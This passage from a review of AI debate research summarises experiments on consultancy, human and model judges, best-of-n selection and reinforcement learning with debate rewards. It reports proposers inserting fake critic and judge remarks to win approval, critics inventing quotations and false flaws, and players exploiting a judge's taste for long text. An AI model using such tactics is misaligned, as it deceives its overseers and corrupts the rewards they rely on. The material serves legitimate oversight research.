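A debate uses more computation than a consultancy, which might explain the gains. To test this, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems, each defending its own answer. Macro-F1 changed by an insignificant 2 points for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by almost 6 for the smaller one. This preliminary control is imperfect because the second consultant defended another answer instead of examining the first.

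A fairly short critique helped the judge more than consultancy's longer defence of the answer. In the larger Qwen pairing, 11% of verdicts were wrong when the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening, compared with 20% under consultancy. The single critique also used fewer tokens, about 31,000 per problem compared with 38,000. In the two puzzle pairings, too, it was more accurate than consultancy and used fewer tokens.

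The later speeches added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. For the smaller Qwen pairing, the speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the judge was no more accurate overall. Anyone who needs a single verdict can save money by asking for only one critique. The later speeches might still be useful for training the debaters, but the experiment didn't test this.

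#### A stronger judge gains less

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model already used as proposer and critic. Macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while under debate it stayed at about 0.84. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge already found most of what the critic would have pointed out. With the simpler instructions as well, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

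Debate is therefore most useful when a developer has a capable critic but must rely on a weaker judge, for example because people make the final decision. The researchers recommend measuring the critic's lead over the judge on a small labelled sample before using debate.

Incorrect benchmark labels can make debate look less reliable than it is. In earlier experiments by two of the same researchers, debate appeared to raise the false-positive rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the answer, but the benchmark turned out to be at fault. An automated review found problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task specified a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test required nine entries instead of ten. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge rightly accepted them, but the benchmark counted this as an error.

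### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested people as well as models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. One statement in each pair was true. One pair contrasted a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with a research programme that the government had dropped as unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

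The study analysed judgments from 507 people in five different setups and from models in more than 40 experiments. Judges chose a statement and gave their confidence, then read the debate and chose again. In the main human test, the accuracy of the 92 participants rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way.

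Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Among 80 people who talked with a single consultant, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

The improvement under debate is encouraging, but 57.6% of 92 people is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The group had also started unusually low. Two other groups read debates and then discussed them. After reading, their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, though neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate of the effect. The discussions did not improve accuracy further.

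#### What the models did

The models' results varied more than the paper's title suggests. These judges started with no belief supplied by the researchers:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

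Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were significant. People gained more from debate, but all the larger models were far more accurate both before and after it.

To give the models more to correct, Carro and colleagues instructed each one to hold a true general belief about the topic in half the trials and a false one in the other half. This brought the models close to the humans' starting accuracy. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, both significant gains. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 51% because debate made it slightly more accurate when it held a true belief and slightly less accurate when it held a false one.

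### Task, prior belief or the judge's behaviour

The task explains part of the difference from the code and puzzle results. A judge can trace a program with a new input, but it can't use the text of a debate to check whether Concorde entered service in 1976. It can only compare the claim with its own recall or pick the side that sounds more plausible. The critic's role also differed. It could agree with a correct answer in the code experiments, but each debater in the later study had to defend its assigned statement even if it was false, so every question came with a strong model's argument for the wrong answer.

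Prior knowledge probably explains much of the gap between people and the models that started without an assigned belief. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, as in the experiments with hidden stories. People knew little about these topics and could learn from the debaters. Models had probably seen the facts in training, so they had less to learn and their accuracy had further to fall. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy and debate moved them in opposite directions. Gemma started lower than either, so it had more room to improve, but it became much worse.

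Assigning beliefs to models does not make it fair to compare them with people. The instructions told a model to answer from a given point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view, while a person who kept one presumably believed it. The models' failure to correct assigned beliefs is therefore only a weak sign that they handle evidence worse than people do.

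Differences between models suggest that the effect of debate depends on how the judge behaves. All the models read debates from the same set, and those with assigned beliefs had the same kind of instructions. Yet debate moved Gemini 2.5 Pro toward the correct answer whether its assigned belief was true or false, while it strengthened the false beliefs of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. This resembles the contrast between the Qwen and gpt-oss judges on code, where one judge used a critique to find a new test and the other explained the critique away. Carro and colleagues did not measure how often their judges checked a claim, so it is unclear whether checking accounts for the differences they found.

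Most likely, people gained because they knew less, and models differed from one another because they used arguments differently. Testing this would require questions that people and models find equally hard without any assigned belief. The dataset could also be more reliable, since no specialist reviewed the statements. For example, it labels as true the statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which is true only on a generous reading.

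### Judges who expect the proposer to be right

In practice, judges usually know that a proposer is good, and this can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a chatbot was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four questions on law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, then questioned the chatbot and answered again. The researchers had recorded the chatbot's answers beforehand, and exactly three of the four were right.

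Talking with the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but accepting its answer every time would have scored 75%, so their oversight didn't improve on the chatbot alone. People moved less towards its answer when it was wrong, but not enough to make up for the correct answers they rejected.

Half the participants first read an argument for each of the two answers, which is close to a single-turn debate. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer and were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall, and their stated probabilities were somewhat less reliable. The arguments made people more sceptical, which helps when the proposer is wrong but can hurt when it is right. Better proposers make fewer errors, so scepticism helps less often with them.

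Some people did find real evidence of error. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the chatbot's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot had given the right answer this time. In 40 others, people got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In a second experiment, looking for evidence did not protect people from the bias. After researching a model's answers online, they were more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

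The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they talked with the chatbot for more than one turn. Those working with the chatbot may have succeeded largely by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the chatbot. That advantage will shrink as models become able to answer everything the judge can.

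Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any method of oversight with simply accepting what the model proposes. In the code and puzzle experiments, accepting every answer would have been wrong 26–40% of the time, depending on the pairing, while the judges were wrong 8–22% of the time after a debate. But the gpt-oss judge was wrong only 17% of the time when it saw the answer without a critique, and its error rate was the same after a debate. Beating blind acceptance shows that the judge is useful, but measuring the critic's contribution requires a comparison with the judge working alone.

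## Best-of-n selection through debate

Most experiments with debate measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict. When a system has several proposals and will use only one, it matters more whether a correct proposal ranks first. For example, suppose a judge gives a correct program 0.7 and a wrong one 0.4, and accepts anything above 0.5. If a harsh critic lowers every score by 0.3, the judge wrongly rejects the correct program, but best-of-n still picks it because it still ranks first.

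Arcadia Alignment, a research team in London, wanted to find out which forms of debate are worth using in training, and to do so with little compute. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the team had proposers write their own solutions and measured how often the selected one was correct. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had also used best-of-n to strengthen their debaters, but they set multiple-choice questions and measured the judge's accuracy.

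### Selecting the critique, then the solution

For each question, the proposer writes N solutions and the critic writes M critiques of each one. In the longest version, the proposer also writes R rebuttals to each critique. The judge reads a solution with one of its critiques, plus one rebuttal if there are any, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability the judge gives to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The solutions, critiques and rebuttals form a tree with a score at the end of each branch.

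Selection works backwards through the tree:

1. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques that leave it with the lowest scores.
2. The solution's value is the average score it gets against critiques chosen in this way.
3. The system picks a solution by best-of-n, using these values as scores.

When the debate includes rebuttals, selection starts one level further down, with the proposer favouring replies that raise its score. Arcadia can set the selection pressure on each player separately. The critic picks the best of m candidates and the proposer picks the best of n, and setting either number to 1 makes that player's pick random.

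The probability of selecting each solution follows directly from the ranking. Number the solutions from 1 for the lowest value to N for the highest. If the system draws n of them, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, it selects the solution of rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that every draw ranks r or lower, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below r. Their difference is the probability that the best draw has rank exactly r. With a pool of 50 solutions and n = 10, the system selects the top solution 18% of the time, the second 15%, and one of the top ten 89%. The selection's accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of selecting each correct solution. The same formula, with the order reversed, describes the critic's choice among its critiques.

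#### An example with two critiques

Suppose a correct solution scores 0.6 under one critique and 0.5 under another, while a wrong solution scores 0.9 under a critique that misses its bug and 0.2 under one that finds it. If the critic picks a critique at random, both solutions average 0.55, and the system cannot tell them apart. If the critic always uses the stronger critique, the correct solution wins by 0.5 to 0.2. A best-of-2 critic uses the stronger critique three times out of four, so the correct solution averages 0.525 and the wrong one 0.375.

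With the numbers swapped, the correct solution scores 0.9 under a fair critique and 0.2 under an invented flaw that the judge believes, while the wrong one scores 0.6 and 0.5. The averages are still equal, but the strongest attacks now make the system choose the wrong solution. Selecting for damaging critiques therefore helps only if the worst attack on a wrong solution usually does more damage than the worst attack on a correct one. This depends on both the judge and the critic.

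### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals, and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, was the judge. Each question had 50 solutions, each solution had 50 critiques and each critique had 20 rebuttals, which makes more than 52,000 texts per question. Writing them cost about $500, and judging them cost about $3. Arcadia also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B as judges, and saw broadly the same pattern.

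Ten of the 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The others were puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of the same kind of coloured-grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Arcadia chose questions that Sonnet had solved in one to four of eight attempts, so there was usually a correct solution among plenty of wrong ones.

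When programs were selected on the judge's score alone, with no critic, the selected programs scored higher as n rose from 1 to 20 but were correct less often. Cobbe and colleagues, using a verifier trained for the task, saw accuracy fall only above about 400 solutions per problem. On ARC-AGI-1, selecting on the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the same judge could tell good grids from bad ones without a critic.

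Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. The judge's scores went down and accuracy went up. Some accuracy curves were starting to bend down again at the highest pressure, which may be a sign that selecting from a large enough pool would exploit the judge even with a critic present.

#### Rebuttals

Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on Lean. The judge's scores for the Lean proofs rose more than before, so the proposer was apparently persuading the judge to accept bad proofs.

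The instructions suggest a possible reason. When a critic named an input on which a program failed, the proposer had to trace the program on that input, which gave the judge steps to follow. When a critic said that a lemma in a Lean proof did not exist, the proposer had to state the lemma's name and explain why it applied. A judge that doesn't remember Lean's library can't tell which side is right. If this explanation is correct, rebuttals are most dangerous where both sides can make confident claims that the judge can't check.

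The benefit on the other two tasks seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that speeches after the first critique hardly ever changed the verdict. However, their critic could agree with a solution. Arcadia forbade its critic to concede, so the critic attacked correct solutions too, and the rebuttal was the proposer's only chance to answer false objections. A rebuttal can also change which of two close solutions ranks first without changing the verdict on either, so an experiment that records only verdicts would miss some of its effect.

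Because Arcadia had picked hard questions on purpose, it repeated the experiment on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. The trends were similar, and the rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI-1.

#### Extra thinking instead of debate

Critiques and rebuttals add text, and the extra text might help regardless of its content. To test this, Arcadia Alignment had Sonnet write new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal combined, then selected among them with the judge alone. The solutions improved on all three tasks, but selection still led to judge hacking on two.

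Debate did better than extra thinking on the programming problems and ARC-AGI-1, but worse on Lean. Sonnet seems to have needed to work longer without interruption to find a proof. Because debate only chooses among the solutions in the pool, criticism of a failed attempt couldn't replace that work.

The control matches the length of a single exchange, while the full debate tree used thousands of critiques and tens of thousands of rebuttals per question. The control rules out that any extra text of that length would do as well, but it doesn't show that debate is the best use of $500. A developer could instead spend the money on letting the proposer think much longer or on sampling far more solutions.

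### Stronger critics and counterexamples

Adding a critic helped, but a best-of-10 critic, which selects the strongest of 10 critiques, led to solutions whose accuracy was within the margin of error of those selected with a random critic. Selecting among rebuttals also made no detectable difference. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a contest in which both sides get stronger. If this result holds more widely, much of that contest would be unnecessary.

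There is too little data to establish that a stronger critic helps. On the programming problems, its effect was unclear or slightly negative without rebuttals, but looked mildly positive with rebuttals when the pressure on the proposer was high. Arcadia resampled the questions, solutions and critiques to estimate the uncertainty, and the intervals were too wide to distinguish a small benefit from none. Wide intervals are expected with only ten questions. If the effect typically varied by 20 points from one question to the next, the 95% interval for its average would extend about 12 points either way.

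A larger m gives the critic more influence over the ranking, but it also makes the measurement harder because the result depends on fewer critiques. A best-of-10 critic uses one of the ten harshest critiques 89% of the time, so the other 40 contribute little to the estimate. Some tasks also had little room for improvement, because selecting among solutions with an ordinary critic already brought accuracy close to its ceiling.

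#### A counterexample with the wrong answer

Results varied widely between questions, which the average doesn't show. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly by working out an input on which the program failed. Some but not all of the critic's attempts succeeded, so there were better critiques to select.

One of these problems concerned a random walk on a tree with N arms, each M steps long. The walk starts at the centre, and the task is to calculate how many steps it takes on average to visit every point. The proposer's program used the formula

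N × M × (N × M + N − 1)

A comment in the program showed that the proposer had checked the formula only against the example in the problem statement, where N and M are both 2 and the answer is 20.

In a weak critique, the critic tested two arms of length 1, for which the formula gives 6. It miscalculated the answer as 6 too, so it concluded that the formula happened to be right in this case but insisted that it must fail elsewhere. The judge gave the program a score of 0.59. A stronger critique used the same case, gave 4 as the correct answer, and lowered the score to 0.

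The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches the end of one arm, and reaching the end of the other takes four more steps on average. In general, a tree with two arms of length M is a line, and the walk takes 5M² steps on average, while the program's formula gives 4M² + 2M. The two formulas agree only at M = 2, the example in the problem statement.

The stronger critique was therefore right that the program failed on this input but wrong about the correct answer, yet it completely convinced the judge. A judge that replies in one word can't write out the calculation, so it may have trusted the critique because it was specific and confident. It might trust an equally confident counterexample to a correct program. On half of the programming problems in this experiment, selecting the critiques that lowered scores most also tended to select real counterexamples, but a critic trained against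 such a judge could learn to make up false ones.

#### When no critique finds the error

On another programming problem, a stronger critic lowered accuracy. The program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine, and it used a search that is reliable only if the cost first falls and then rises as the number of machines of one kind increases. The objection in the strongest critique, that the cost might go up and down several times, was correct. But the critique contained no input on which the program gave a wrong answer, and it included an acknowledgment that the search worked in each case tried.

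In one case, an arithmetic error kept the critic from finding real evidence for its objection. It gave the costs of using 0, 1 and 2 machines as 9, 7 and 8, which fit the program's assumption, but the true costs are 9, 10 and 8, which break it. The program would still have found the minimum, because it checks every option when there are only three.

When none of the critiques contains a working counterexample, selecting among them favours those that persuade the judge in some other way. Such critiques may count against wrong programs no more than against correct ones, and sometimes less. Whether selection helps therefore depends on whether the critic can find the error at least occasionally.

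### Averaging over many critiques

With a random critic (m = 1), a solution's value in this experiment is its average score over all 50 critiques. Going from the judge alone to the judge with a random critic therefore both adds criticism and replaces a single score with an average of 50.

Averaging each solution's score over many critiques can by itself make selection much more accurate. Suppose a correct solution deserves a score 0.1 higher than a wrong one, but each critique shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. If these shifts are independent and normally distributed, comparing the solutions after one critique each ranks the correct one first 64% of the time, while comparing their averages over 50 critiques each does so more than 99% of the time. This works even if the critic is bad at choosing its attacks, as long as its errors are mostly random. Averaging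 doesn't help if the judge overrates a solution regardless of what the critic writes.

A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's study separated the two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging over more of them had a large effect on accuracy, while using them to find the harshest critique had very little effect, except on the programming problems with rebuttals. This probably explains much of the null result. The ordinary critic was already a strong baseline because Arcadia averaged over so many of its critiques.

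*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 experiment with a much simpler judge, had a similar result. The judge was a small image classifier that could see only 4 of an image's 36 squares. An agent named what the image showed and picked squares to support its claim, either alone (consultancy) or with an opponent picking some of them (debate). As the agent searched harder for squares that would convince a fixed judge, its claims became less accurate under consultancy on all six sets of images, by 3.1% to 22.8%, while accuracy under debate stayed about level. But even at its best, debate was at most 2.9% more accurate than consultancy with randomly chosen squares, which in effect combined the judge's opinions on many random samples of the image. The opponent mainly limited judge hacking and added little to what the judge could already work out from random evidence.

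A developer choosing among existing proposals may get most of the benefit of a carefully optimised critic by averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques of each proposal. In training, each answer might receive only one critique, which would make each reward much noisier. Training can average out this noise over many steps, but it will take longer.

### How well best-of-n stands in for training

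Arcadia Alignment considers success under best-of-n necessary but not sufficient for a form of debate to work in training. It is not sufficient because training, unlike best-of-n, changes the proposer, and what the proposer learns on one question carries over to others. If the proposer found a phrase that makes the judge approve almost anything, training would teach it to reuse that phrase on other questions, whereas best-of-n would not because it searches separately on each question.

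The claim that a protocol must succeed under best-of-n to succeed in training is less certain, because training can also improve the critic. On the machine problem, no critique in the pool contained a working counterexample, so selection could not find one, but a trained critic might learn to do the arithmetic correctly. A protocol could therefore fail under best-of-n and still succeed in training, especially if the starting critic can almost find the errors.

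Best-of-n also puts much less optimization pressure on the proposer than reinforcement learning can. By the formula Gao and colleagues used, best-of-20 moves the proposer about 2 nats from its original distribution, and even always picking the top solution from a pool of 50 would move it only 3.9. Arcadia replies that best-of-n raised the judge's scores by more than 20 percentage points, far more than a single training step would, and was enough to cause judge hacking on the programming problems. That makes it a reasonable test of the direction early training would push the proposer. But Arcadia also suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one, and its pools were probably too small to reach that point.

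#### Judges and debaters that cannot think first

The one-word judge is a practical compromise. Best-of-n needs finely graded scores, but a judge that reasons before answering gives only a yes or a no each time. If it judged every solution five times, many solutions would tie at five out of five. On the programming problems, Arcadia also tried letting the Qwen judge reason, averaging eight verdicts for each exchange. Accuracy rose when the judge worked alone, but the other results barely changed. Critiques from the stronger Sonnet helped this judge more than its own extra reasoning did. Arcadia didn't run this check on the puzzles or the proofs.

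The debaters' lack of hidden reasoning may matter more. Arcadia switched it off in Sonnet to save money, so the critic had to start its attack before finding a flaw. It often announced several flaws and found that they weren't real before reaching one that was. By then, the judge had good reason to doubt the critic. A critic with hidden reasoning would present only the flaw that held up, and would probably find more counterexamples. The null result for stronger critics thus applies to seriously handicapped critics working on questions where ordinary criticism was often enough.

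Wu and colleagues found that a critic trained along with the proposer was more effective than a fixed one, although an outside validator checked its criticisms. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary training runs with only a model as judge, fixed critics did no better than no critic.

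## Reinforcement learning with debate as the reward

When debate verdicts supply the training reward, the proposer becomes more likely to write answers like those that won, and the critic becomes more likely to raise objections like those that succeeded. Each model adapts to the judge and to the other model. If a critic keeps exposing wrong answers with small counterexamples, the proposer may learn to try small cases first, and the critic then has to find another way to expose errors. Either model can also learn a trick that wins on one problem and use it on others.

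### Earlier experiments

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a proposer and a judge in turn, with no critic. Both were GPT-4-family models, and the judge was usually far smaller. The tasks were GSM8K problems and 100,000 similar ones generated with ChatGPT. The proposer was instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. It earned reward for convincing the judge with correct solutions when helpful and with wrong solutions when sneaky.

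In each round, the judge first learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the answer key and solutions by the original proposer and the proposers from earlier rounds. The proposer then trained in both roles against the new judge. Both models started every round from their original weights, so only the judge's training examples changed between rounds.

The judge became harder to fool. In later rounds, the sneaky proposer needed more training before its wrong solutions scored as well as correct ones, and its mistakes became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the judges with newly trained sneaky proposers. Judges with a thousandth of the proposer's pretraining compute remained vulnerable for several rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against judges with a hundredth of the proposer's compute.

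The experiment also showed a trade-off between accuracy and checkability. A proposer rewarded only for correct answers solved the most problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than the untrained proposer's solutions. The helpful proposer's solutions stayed as easy to check as the untrained proposer's. It solved more problems than the untrained proposer but fewer than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. They think the tax may be partly avoidable, for example if one model solves the problem and another writes up the solution.

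The method required an answer key, both to train the judge and to reward the proposer. Developers who have a key can use it directly as the reward, so the method's value for harder tasks depends on whether the trained proposer also writes checkable solutions to those tasks. The researchers used only one easy dataset and did not test this.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on two-choice questions from QuALITY, the story-reading test used in the early debate experiments. Model judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade a judge did not improve the judges' accuracy. However, they assigned each debater an answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. The result therefore shows that trained debaters can inform a judge,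 but not that debate teaches a proposer to give better answers of its own.

### Training on mathematics problems

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested reinforcement learning with debate as the reward. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts are the reward. The proposer and critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash class model under different prompts, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the AIME math competition. The researchers used half for training and half for validation, and they used the answer key only to measure the results.

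Each debate had up to four steps:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic also reasons privately, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. In the longer version, the proposer writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

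For example, if six of eight verdicts accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The baseline has no critic, and the judge sees only the solution. Another run used the answer key as the reward to show roughly how well the model could do.

In this experiment, the proposer and critic both learned throughout training while the judge stayed fixed, whereas the OpenAI experiment used alternating phases. For each problem, the training program picked one turn of the debate at random, sampled several versions of it, continued the debate from each version to the end, and updated the model on that turn only. In debates with one solution and one critique, about half the updates trained the proposer and half trained the critic.

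#### How the researchers measured hacking

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the answer key:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong answers. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a guessing judge has an MCC of about 0. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, the judge accepted 18 of 20 correct answers and 24 of 80 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.49. After the proposers learned to get 72 of the 80 wrong answers accepted, the MCC was exactly 0.

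The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it can detect hacking by either player. But it can fall without hacking, because as a proposer improves, its remaining mistakes are on harder problems, where the judge is more likely to go wrong too. A falling MCC is stronger evidence of hacking when the proposer's accuracy also falls.

### Accuracy and approval over training

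In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while its MCC declined steadily, and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, approval rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key.

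The stability matters more than the 2-point lead, because a developer without an answer key couldn't identify the baseline's peak and would probably train past it, losing accuracy. The lead is also less certain than the paper's 99.9% probability suggests. The researchers acknowledge that their calculation is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent. It pools four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the 45% also depends on a single run with the answer key.

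Part of the stability may come from slower training. Debate used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two-player game stable, and spent only half of each batch on solutions. These differences alone would delay judge hacking. The researchers report no baseline at the lower rate. However, accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. If the critic had only slowed training, accuracy would probably have started to fall in the remaining 60%.

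Kenton and colleagues matched critics and proposers from different points in training to see whether either was still learning. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%. The researchers don't know why accuracy leveled off below the level reached with the answer key.

#### Tricks spread more easily than mathematics

A further experiment used only 20% of the training problems. When the answer key was the reward, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the reward was the judge's approval, although accuracy on new problems still suffered. The researchers suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach the proposer a trick that works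 on every problem.

### What the transcripts show

The baseline proposer learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One sample problem asks for the number of possible afternoon typing orders when a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so that the order depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are typed.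 After its solution, the proposer added invented comments from a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found the logic clean, and predicted an easy win. The real judge repeated the proposer's argument and accepted it.

Under debate, the late-stage proposer no longer behaved like this, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one transcript, it had to find the smallest value of E(8 − E), where E is a sum of three ratios. It showed that E must be at least 3.62 and assumed that E could equal this bound. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that at this value a certain equation has one real solution instead of the three that the problem needs. The judge confirmed this after several pages of algebra but never found the true minimum. Without the critique, the judge might easily have accepted the proposer's answer of about 15.86, which is close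 to the correct value of about 15.97.

In a third transcript, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the case and rejected the objection. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often critiques helped or bluffs failed.

### The critic also learns to mislead

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even though its standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. A prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. As in the earlier example of a critic rewarded for persuading the judge, the critic gets nothing for conceding but 0.125 for a quibble that changes one of the eight verdicts. With a proposer that is right 75% of the time, most of the critic's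 training is on correct solutions, where it can gain reward only by misleading the judge.

With the standard judge and a word limit, this did little damage. The critic pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped and quibbled about wording, such as whether a number had to be real. It sometimes won a few verdicts with these quibbles, but rarely a majority.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The untrained proposer could solve nearly two thirds of the problems, so many of these wins were probably over correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which a Qwen proposer became more accurate while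 its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

The word limit is a crude remedy because it also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Tuning the limit could be difficult without an answer key. A developer would notice if a critic won nearly every debate, but on a hard task the critic might be right.

The proposer's hacking of the judge was thus largely suppressed throughout the main experiment, but the critic began hacking the judge too. In RLAC, by contrast, an outside validator checks each criticism, so the critic gets no reward for persuading a judge.

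#### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

The critic may have plateaued early because it had reached the limit of its ability. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or changed its verdict too rarely. Better critics may therefore be of limited use if the judge doesn't recognise a good critique.

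The judge also has a harder task than finding a flaw, because it must decide whether the final answer is correct. A solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself even after the critic has found the flaw.

### Weaker judges and dishonest players

To weaken the judge, the researchers switched off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge faster than it hacked the standard one. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, validation accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a critique alone. The standard judge gained nothing from rebuttals, probably because its judgments were already robust.

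The arguments behind these figures were poor. The critic mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed when there was no rebuttal. Allowing a rebuttal made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics, even though the proposer replied with capital letters and accusations. Hacking was slower in this setting, but both players were still plainly trying to manipulate the judge.

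Accuracy can rise even while a critic deceives the judge, possibly because training, like best-of-n, favours the higher-scoring of several solutions to the same problem. A bluff that lowers all their scores equally doesn't change which one scores best.

Kenton and colleagues also tested prompts that told the players to be dishonest. One told the proposer to hide a mistake that led to a wrong answer. The proposer's accuracy was much lower at first, but in most settings training raised it to a similar peak. By then the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems, presumably because that was an easier way to win. In one early transcript, the proposer showed that its own method had failed and then answered 1,024 without explanation, and the judge rejected the answer.

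The researchers also tried prompting the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. When paired with the weakened judge, this critic kept inventing errors until the end of training. This lowered the judge's MCC, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. The researchers note that these tests are mild. A model that follows an instruction to deceive may stop deceiving much more readily than one that has learned to deceive in training.

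#### Remedies without a critic

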